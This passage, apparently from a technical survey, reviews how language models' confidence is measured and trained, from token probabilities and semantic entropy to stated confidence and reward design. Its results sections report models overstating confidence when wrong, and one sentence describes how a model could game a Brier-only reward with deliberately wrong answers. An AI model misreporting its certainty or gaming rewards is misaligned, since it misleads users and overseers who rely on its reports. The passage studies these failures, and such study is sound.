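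Wagner and Abend use this argument against several published studies. Yona and colleagues (2024) compared how firmly models worded their answers with how likely the models were to generate them, and treated a large gap as a failure to express uncertainty. One of their questions was when Mark Bils was born. Wagner and Abend reply that if no other date is more likely, a model should give the same date every time, whether it states the date flatly or adds "not sure". A high string probability therefore doesn't make the hedge wrong. On their view, much of what researchers call overconfidence in chat models is a category error, because there was no reason to expect the two probabilities to match.

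The argument is convincing for chat models, whose training rewards the best response, but it fits base models less well. When Kadavath and colleagues gave base models multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the letters came close to the models' accuracy, even though the best way to score points would have been to put all the probability on one letter. Pre-training with log loss encourages this match, because the text after a question usually comes from someone who knew the answer. Wagner and Abend accept that the probabilities match when a writer has seen the outcome and reports it faithfully.

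Overconfidence in chat models does not prove the argument either, because reward models that favor confident responses could also cause it. A string probability that is far too high can still be useful for ranking answers, as Plaut and colleagues found with lettered options.

### Odds given in the prompt

Other work tests whether token probabilities match odds given in the prompt, so that no answer is right or wrong. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles and measures the probability a model assigns to each color as the next word. GPT-4o gave red 99.7 percent, but the correct probability was 50.2 percent. On the marble questions, a rule that always gives 70 percent to the more numerous color came closer to the correct odds than any of the 12 chat models tested.

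The best-policy argument could explain why GPT-4o chose red, the better bet. But the researchers had told the chat models to match the numbers, and some errors follow no sensible policy. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini favored purple for all 100 pairs of numbers, including those with more white marbles. Lovering and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models predicting coin flips leaned toward heads and toward whichever outcome the prompt mentioned first.

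### Correcting for length

The simplest substitute takes the average log-probability of the tokens instead of the sum:

length-normalized probability = exp( (1/N) × Σ ln p(token) ),

where N is the number of tokens. Both answers in the earlier example, with 20 and 100 tokens at 0.95, now score 0.95.

The correction assumes that longer answers are no more doubtful than short ones. Kuhn and colleagues note that this assumption is sometimes roughly true but has little theoretical justification. The correction also lets high probabilities on easy words mask a low probability on a doubtful one, as does the average of token probabilities that *BaseCal* uses.

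How well the score separates right answers from wrong ones varies widely. On TriviaQA, Abbasli and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to chance, and 0.79 for GPT-4. A higher score can even predict a wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B with and without written reasoning. A higher log-probability predicted that the answer was right when the model answered without reasoning, but that it was wrong when the model used reasoning.

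### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) is a self-check like the one Terven and colleagues used. After the model proposes an answer, it is given a second prompt to judge whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false, and the probability it assigns to "(A)" is taken as its confidence. Like other lettered questions, this avoids the problems of wording and length.

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school mathematics and computer programs. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, its calibration improved a lot, but it improved less at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For their largest model, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than answers overall.

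Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them also helped. If the samples name Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, they give the model some evidence against Monroe. The benefit was clear for short answers and smaller for programs and mathematics.

P(True) depends on the model's ability to recognize its own errors. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size had more trouble judging their own samples than samples from smaller models. A model tends to rate the answers it is likely to generate as plausible when it evaluates them.

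### Predicting whether the model can answer

P(IK), short for "I know", is an estimate of whether the model will answer a question correctly, made before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model that produces this one probability, then trained it as follows:

1. Sample 30 answers to each question and mark them.
2. If 20 are right, add 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know" to the training data.
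3. Train on these labels with log loss, which is lowest for this question at a probability of 20/30, or 0.67.

The table gives results for a model with 52 billion weights. The last column shows results after training on the first four tasks together, so the school mathematics problems were new to the model in both cases.

| Questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
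|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well but was badly calibrated on them. On the passages, it was low for nearly every question. However, P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, which suggests it had learned more than a list of trivia topics.

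P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question correctly, may measure how hard the question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data and found that each predicted its own success only slightly better than the other's. A high P(IK) also doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows the answer, since some questions are easy to guess. Someone asked for a composite number who picks a number from 1 to 100 at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, even without knowing what "composite" means.

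### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is sample agreement, the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* used it to compare base and chat models. The measure doesn't require token probabilities or graded answers, but software has to determine which answers mean the same thing.

Kuhn and colleagues made this step explicit in semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings:

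1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get p(c), the probability of meaning c.
4. Calculate −Σ p(c) ln p(c) over all the groups.

A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples as p(c). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that it works about as well, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The first two rows below adapt an example from Kuhn and colleagues about the capital of France. The third row is about the capital of Australia.

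| Ten sampled answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "Paris", 4 "Rome", 1 "London" | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 "Paris", 4 "It's Paris", 1 "London" | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 10 "Sydney" | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the groups have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy over groups is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33. Ordinary entropy can't distinguish a model that gives different cities from one that gives the same city in different words. Neither measure detects the error when the model answers "Sydney" all ten times.

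Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a base model with 30 billion weights. The method's AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings without computing entropy gave an AUROC of 0.79, so grouping answers by meaning provides much of the benefit.

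Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger comparison on six chat models and five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC over all 30 combinations. The trained classifier is a simplified form of P(IK) that takes the model's internal activations as input.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings, length-normalized | 0.691 |
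| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy varied little between models, with averages from 0.78 to 0.81. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for today's much stronger models.

The grouping can go wrong. A model asked when a television service launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Correct answers can also be flagged when a question has many good answers, such as the one about desert animals. Like the trust score, semantic entropy is not a probability, so Chow's rule can't use it directly.

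### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another sample might well differ. They say it doesn't help when a model has learned a misconception and repeats it.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same response, word for word, in all ten samples for about 12 percent of its false answers on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The share would presumably be higher if it included answers with the same meaning but different wording. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), errors that repeat across samples stay as common or become more common as models get larger.

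That study drew 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Althoubi cites its result for semantic entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.88 on other errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a self-consistent error has zero entropy, while the samples for many correct answers vary somewhat, which makes those answers look more doubtful. The study's other detection methods, some of which don't rely on agreement, also had clear trouble with these errors.

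Reasoning seems to make a model's remaining errors more alike. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, sampled eight answers to each problem, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If four of six wrong answers are identical and the other two are each unique, the chance is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. Reasoning raised the average chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on competition mathematics. It also raised the average in all nine comparisons limited to problems that were hard in both modes.

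With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right also fell from 37 to 14 percent. A user of a reasoning model therefore sees fewer wrong answers, but disagreement among samples is less likely to reveal those that remain.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers that chat models had given with an average probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among ten samples barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another, where 0.5 is chance. This is a hard test, because samples rarely disagree when probabilities are this high. The entropy of the model's token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73, so it still carried some information about which answers were wrong.

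*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests rewording the prompt as well as sampling repeatedly. An answer that changes with the wording is likely to be a guess, while a false answer that stays the same however the question is worded probably reflects something false or incomplete in the training data. Rewording therefore helps to diagnose the cause of an error, but consistent answers still need to be checked because they can be false.

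That check needs outside information. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection with a classifier that draws on a second model, and *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes calculating the vote and the entropy across several models' answers. Both methods help only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same web text may share a popular misconception.

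### One response or many

P(True) estimates the chance that a particular answer is right, while P(IK) estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration from capability calibration in the same way. Response calibration compares confidence with the correctness of a given response, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Capability calibration compares confidence with the model's expected accuracy μ, the share of right answers it would give if it answered the same question infinitely many times.

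Suppose μ is 0.7 and the model reports a confidence of 0.9. The expected Brier score against single responses is (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25, by the formula that shows the score to be proper. Capability calibration counts only the first term, 0.04, and leaves out the 0.21 that comes from the randomness of the responses.

The difference between μ, the chance that a single response is right, and the outcome of one response matters when a system can try more than once. If μ is 0.2, the chance of at least one right answer in four tries is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. An estimate based only on one wrong response would be zero. Yang and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, predicting for each problem whether 64 tries would include a right answer. Predictions from the known outcome of one response had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for predictions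 from a probe, a simple trained function of the model's activations before it answers.

They also compared ways of estimating μ. On TriviaQA, the probe's mean squared error was 0.10 to 0.12 across three models. Asking each model whether it could answer the question, and using the probability of "Yes" as the estimate, gave errors of 0.17 to 0.33, while random numbers would give errors of 0.26 to 0.29. Part of the probe's advantage came from its training on marked answers. When they used such answers to correct the "Yes" probabilities, the errors fell to 0.14 to 0.17.

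Capability calibration suits decisions about a question, such as how many attempts to make or which model to use. It can't help a user choose between two answers to the same question, since both get the same confidence. It also loses much of its meaning for a model that follows the best policy and always gives its top-ranked answer. The model's μ is then 0 or 1 on every question, so a confidence of 0.7 can only describe how often the model is right across many questions.

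### Confidence in single claims

Resampling a whole long answer is not enough to estimate confidence in each of its claims, because the samples may cover different facts. For example, one version of a biography may describe a person's family, while another describes their career.

Farquhar and colleagues measured uncertainty separately for each claim in a longer text. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They then calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the questions to get the claim's uncertainty score. This score identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

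Abbasli and colleagues score each claim with a weighted average:

confidence = α × share of sampled responses containing the claim + (1 − α) × the model's own assessment,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on separate questions if possible. The assessment is either a confidence that the model puts into words or the length-normalized probability of the claim. If eight of ten responses contain a claim, the assessment is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the confidence is 0.85.

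For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the method reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for temperature scaling of the string probability. But it was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.77, and its Brier score was also worse. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, its ECE was higher than that of the uncorrected string probability.

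*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) calculates a model's confidence by combining its certainty about a claim with the consistency of its explanations. The model judges the claim true or false, and its certainty is the gap between the probabilities of those two answers. It then explains the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. For "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a well-informed model will mention Canberra both times, so the explanations won't contradict each other.

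On scientific claims, the certainty score had an ECE of 12.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 23.5 percent for the model's stated confidence. An error of 13 points is still large. The score is also not a natural probability, because a model evenly split between "true" and "false" gets a certainty of 0, although a guess would be right half the time on a balanced set of claims.

Splitting an answer into claims doesn't help when the model is wrong about a claim. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the method of Abbasli and colleagues had an ECE of 41 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 12 percent for temperature scaling. Cross-examination, in which a language model asks follow-up questions and looks for contradictions, brought GPT-4o's ECE down to 11 percent, but for Mistral-7B it had an ECE of almost 100 percent. Abbasli and colleagues recommend combining confidence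 with active checks, such as cross-examination or a search for evidence.

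## Confidence that models state in words or numbers

The easiest way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask the model how confident it is. The confidence that current models state usually gives some indication of whether an answer is right, but it is often too high on hard questions and varies too little between questions. Training models with a reward for accurate confidence corrects most of this error on familiar kinds of questions, but less of it on new kinds.

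### Why researchers ask for a number

Many companies sell access to their models through interfaces that return text without token probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities, but they couldn't get usable probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3. Any model that writes text can state its confidence in a single response, whereas measuring agreement between sampled answers takes several.

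Token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written that the answer must be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, whether or not C is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) calculated the average probability of the answer tokens for one such model in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. These averages were poor estimates of the chance that an answer was right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 36 percent. They still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other measure tried on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.72.

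Researchers ask models for their confidence in different ways. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, and tell the model that 100 means certain and 25 means a guess. They count a refusal or an unreadable response as a random answer with confidence 0.25, because leaving these out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. Michael and colleagues instead ask for a probability for every option and rescale the numbers if they don't sum to one. If a model writes 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, its confidence in the first option becomes 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67.

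### Early work

Lin, Hilton and Evans believed their paper *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) was the first to show that a language model could state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They used GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, and 21 kinds of arithmetic task. They split each kind into subtasks, for example by the number of digits, and measured how often GPT-3 was right on each subtask. They then trained the model to state that percentage as its confidence after each answer. If GPT-3 got 30 percent of a subtraction subtask right, they labelled every answer in that subtask "30%".

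They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on two new sets. One contained multiplication and division problems, and the other contained questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
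| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on questions with several right answers, where the probability of one exact answer is a poor measure of confidence. On multiplication and division, it did no better than giving every question the same confidence. The fine-tuned model was underconfident on the questions with several right answers. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65 percent on those tasks but 21 percent on the training tasks, so the model had mostly learned to write low numbers. It also seemed to write only numbers that had appeared in its training examples.

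Later researchers asked chat models for their confidence without specially training them to give it. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, according to Damani and colleagues. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) says only that this can happen, and treats a stated confidence as one noisy observation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high but tended to improve in more capable models.

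More recently, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probabilities had similar ECEs for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, with stated confidence often slightly better. Token probabilities tended to be higher, as one would expect after chat training has concentrated them on a single answer.

### ConfidenceBench

Because developers rarely publish calibration results themselves, most of the evidence on current models comes from outside researchers.

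ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions. Its first author wrote them by hand and keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. The rest ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day.

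ffrench-Constant and colleagues put every question to 15 models three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, against 0.1875 for random guessing. A volunteer with internet access and exactly one minute per question scored 0.105. With only 200 questions, chance could easily move a Brier score by 0.01, so these three results are effectively tied, and another volunteer might have done much better or worse.

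More reasoning seems to help up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low reasoning setting, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high. Within each generation of a model family, the larger model had the better score. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

On the unknowable questions, models usually gave a confidence of 25, the value the prompt had suggested for a guess. The stronger models were right far more often than one time in four, so the options probably contained clues, and the models may have given low confidence partly because they were following the prompt. Most refusals came from OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models when a question asked for a word from a copyrighted book. Each refusal adds 0.1875 to the total on average, so a model's score on those questions partly reflects its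 developer's copyright policy.

### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, and planned and registered most of the analysis in advance. The models' average confidence was 88 percent and their average accuracy was 79 percent. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6 percent right. But all except the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them.

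These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability that the guess falls within each margin. The models' confidence averaged 34.2 percent for a one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6 percent, and 80.5 percent for a 20-year margin, where the actual probability was 92.0 percent.

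Psychologists described the same hard–easy effect in people in the 1970s. The simplest explanation is regression to the mean, which can produce the effect without any general tendency to exaggerate. Confidence is a noisy indicator of accuracy, so when questions become harder, it falls less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's average confidence on a set of questions equals 0.4 plus half its accuracy. If its accuracy is 0.9, its confidence is 0.85, which is 0.05 too low. If its accuracy falls to 0.5, its confidence falls only to 0.65, which is 0.15 too high.

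The overall gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions. A test with more logic puzzles would have shown a larger gap, and one made up entirely of science trivia would have shown underconfidence. The researchers analyzed only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

LifeEval also revealed a large difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models.

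| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that the guess is right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 3.7% | 15.0% |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5 percent | 61.1% | 91.4% |
| Correlation of confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Both groups guessed about equally well, so the chat models' problem was almost entirely their confidence. Claude Haiku 3, for example, guessed right 53 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of 80 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the chat group also included smaller and older models. The models may also have seen the life tables in training, although this would have helped both their guesses and their confidence.

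### Open problems that a model chose itself

The largest gap between confidence and success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which applies differential equations to curved shapes. The model had to choose problems it gave at least a 50 percent chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and to state a probability for each. It made its forecasts on August 12, 2026, and worked on the problems until September 1.

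The main result covers 87 of the 100 problems. Of the 13 excluded, eight had been solved before the forecasts, two of them by the model itself while it was preparing the list. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. For the other two, the model's answer relied on the study's wording leaving out a condition, so it didn't settle the intended problem. The model solved nine of the 87, or 10.3 percent, with proofs checked by computer. Its average forecast was 61.7 percent. Counting every solution out of the original 100 gives 13 percent, so the exclusions make little difference.

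| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent for every problem. The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing which problems to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75 percent, but only 5 of the other 70. AUROC was 0.714, although with nine successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.9. Some of the nine were also related, since the model solved two of them with one argument and three with another.

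The way the model chose the problems inflates the gap, because selecting problems with high estimates favors those the model overestimated. For example, if a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems, its noisy estimates might be 5 percent for 900 of them and 55 percent for the other 100. The average estimate would be correct, at 10 percent. But if researchers ask only for problems with an estimated chance of at least 50 percent, they get the 100 overestimated ones, and the model solves about 10 percent of those instead of the 55 percent it forecast.

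Every forecast had to be at least 50 percent, so with only nine problems solved, the gap had to be at least 40 points. The model may also have raised some estimates to fill the list of 100 it was asked for. The forecasts were still poorly calibrated, because a calibrated model would have solved about 60 percent of the problems it gave a 60 percent chance, however it had chosen them. But the 51-point gap is weak evidence of how the model would do on a random sample of open problems, where it might have given most a very low chance.

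### Answers from a folder of documents

Models increasingly work as agents that search files and run programs before they answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models as agents on 41 questions about finance and insurance. Each model searched a folder of invented documents, then gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had used. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones.

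GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41 questions three times each using the folders of relevant documents, and it gave a confidence of at least 90 percent for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5 percent, but only 82.9 percent of the answers were right. On an easier test of reading charts, its average confidence was 97.9 percent and its accuracy was 97.1 percent. The model looked almost perfectly calibrated on the charts only because the questions were easy enough for its accuracy to match its nearly constant confidence.

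Claude Fable 5 did better. When it gave a confidence of 90 or more, it was right 94.8 percent of the time with only the relevant documents and 88.9 percent with the mixed folder. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 94 percent in both conditions. When its confidence was in the eighties, it was right about 65 percent of the time.

In the audit, 72 percent of the wrong answers from the mixed folders came with a confidence of 80 or more. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems, because even a calibrated model can make most of its mistakes at high confidence if it is usually right. The grading software also counted some correct, confident answers as wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" when it expected "$8.4 million". A provisional correction of the grading lowered the share to about 50 percent. The comparison of confidence with accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol is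 more informative, but it uses the same grading and only 41 different questions.

### Does the number describe the answer or the model?

If some models state high confidence and others low confidence regardless of the question, the number reflects the model more than the answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) found this pattern in six models. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had written short answers to "What is happiness? Are you happy?". The models had to match each text to the age and sex of its writer and state a confidence for each match. Random matching would get a third of the matches right on average.

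The first two columns come from sessions in which the models received only the texts. The correlations also include sessions with extra context, such as a note that the texts came from a biology exam.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
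| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and the most confident, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5, was among the least confident. Within each model, confidence was either almost unrelated to whether a match was right or slightly higher for wrong matches.

However, the study has only three texts, and Lee chose them because they are misleading. The 17-year-old writes formally and the 45-year-old casually, so a model that associates formal writing with age will be confident for a reason that doesn't hold for these texts. Repeating the same three texts in more than a thousand sessions measures the models' reactions to them precisely, but it can't show how confidence behaves on questions in general. Confidence also varied little within each model, which limits how strongly it could correlate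 with anything.

When questions vary more in difficulty, stated confidence can be much more informative. The reasoning models' correlation of 0.94 on LifeEval is one example. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence and was right more often when it was more confident. How informative stated confidence is therefore depends on both the model and the variety of the questions. The same number can also mean very different things when a user switches models. In Lee's table, a threshold of 0.8 would accept most of DeepSeek V4's matches and few of Claude Fable 5's.

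The form of the request also affects the confidence that models state. In other sessions, Lee asked the models to divide 100 percent among the three possible writers of each text. DeepSeek V4's percentages had an average entropy of 1.11 bits, compared with 1.58 for an even split. At that entropy, its top choice could have received at most about 73 percent on average, well below the 88 percent it had stated when asked for a single confidence.

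### Rewarding accurate confidence

The usual reward for training reasoning models is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. It takes no account of confidence, so a model can claim certainty without any penalty. Damani and colleagues have the model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence r, and use the reward

reward = y − (r − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one with confidence 0.9 loses 0.81, and a wrong one with confidence 0.1 loses only 0.01.

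If the chosen answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the proof that the score is proper. Subtracting this from the expected point for a right answer, p, gives

expected reward = p² − (r − p)².

The second term is zero only when r = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The average score is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with p = 0.7 scores 0.49 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.7, and 0.40 if it states 1.

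Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0. With the combined reward, that answer gets 0, while any answer with a chance of being right gets more than 0 on average if its confidence is accurate. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss doesn't work, although log loss is also proper. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and an accurate confidence would then get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for proper scores whose penalties have an upper limit.

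The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested the model on more HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

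| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 7% | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 3% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21% | 0.68 |

The combined reward removed nearly all the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. It also did better than a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the answers were right. On the other question sets, the model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 21 percent, less than half that of the model trained only for correctness, but still too large for anyone to read its confidence as a probability. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when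 asked the same question several times.

The combined reward's advantage over a separate judge was less clear in mathematics. After training on mathematics problems, the judge and the model trained with the combined reward both had an ECE of 10 percent on similar problems, but the judge was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

Part of the benefit came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without this step, the ECE of the model trained with the combined reward rose from 3 to 9 percent on HotpotQA. The analysis could not replace the reward, since asking the model trained only for correctness to write one still left its ECE at 34 percent, down from 37.

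Finlay and colleagues argue that training should also depend on when the model states its confidence. Their model states it twice, before reasoning and after answering. Before reasoning, the best available estimate is how often the model solves that question, so they train the first confidence on the share of several attempts that are right. After answering, the model can also use what it has written, so they train the second on whether that particular answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 0.75 for all eight, and the second is 1 for the six right answers and 0 for the two wrong ones. For a model with 7 billion weights, this reduced ECE on mathematics problems by 52.5 percent compared with the best method that asks for confidence only once.

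### Why stated confidence bunches at a few values

Models rewarded for accurate confidence often keep using a few high numbers, because reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model writes. Wang and colleagues calculate how much this slows training.

If a model states confidence value i with probability π_i, the pressure of training on that value's logit is

π_i × (average reward for value i − average reward overall).

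Suppose a model's answers to some type of question are right half the time, and it states 0.95 in 99 percent of its responses and 0.5 in the other 1 percent. The average Brier penalty is 0.4525 for stating 0.95 and 0.25 for stating 0.5. Stating 0.5 is better, but the pressure toward it is only 0.002. If the model stated each value half the time, the pressure would be 0.05, or 25 times as strong.

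This helps explain why Qwen3-8B's AUROC didn't rise when Wang and colleagues trained it with the combined reward. The model had only shifted probability among its usual confidence values until they were about right on average. Damani and colleagues saw AUROC rise from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA. One possible reason is that they started from a base model, while Qwen3-8B had already been through training that left its confidence concentrated on high values. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports a real improvement, in which a model that had been confident when wrong became uncertain when wrong.

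As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the share that are right and its own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60 percent of the responses are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. Many questions have only right or only wrong responses, which makes 61 percent of the targets exactly 0 or 1. To correct for this, they sample equally from every target value. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learns reasoning only from right ones. The extra round improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

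*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) uses the relative probability of two reserved special tokens as the model's confidence, instead of having the model write a number. That probability can take any value, and training can adjust it directly without relying on the model to generate a better number. The study reports that this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those it compared on mathematics and programming, but it requires access to token probabilities, which users of many commercial models don't have.

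### Accuracy or consistency

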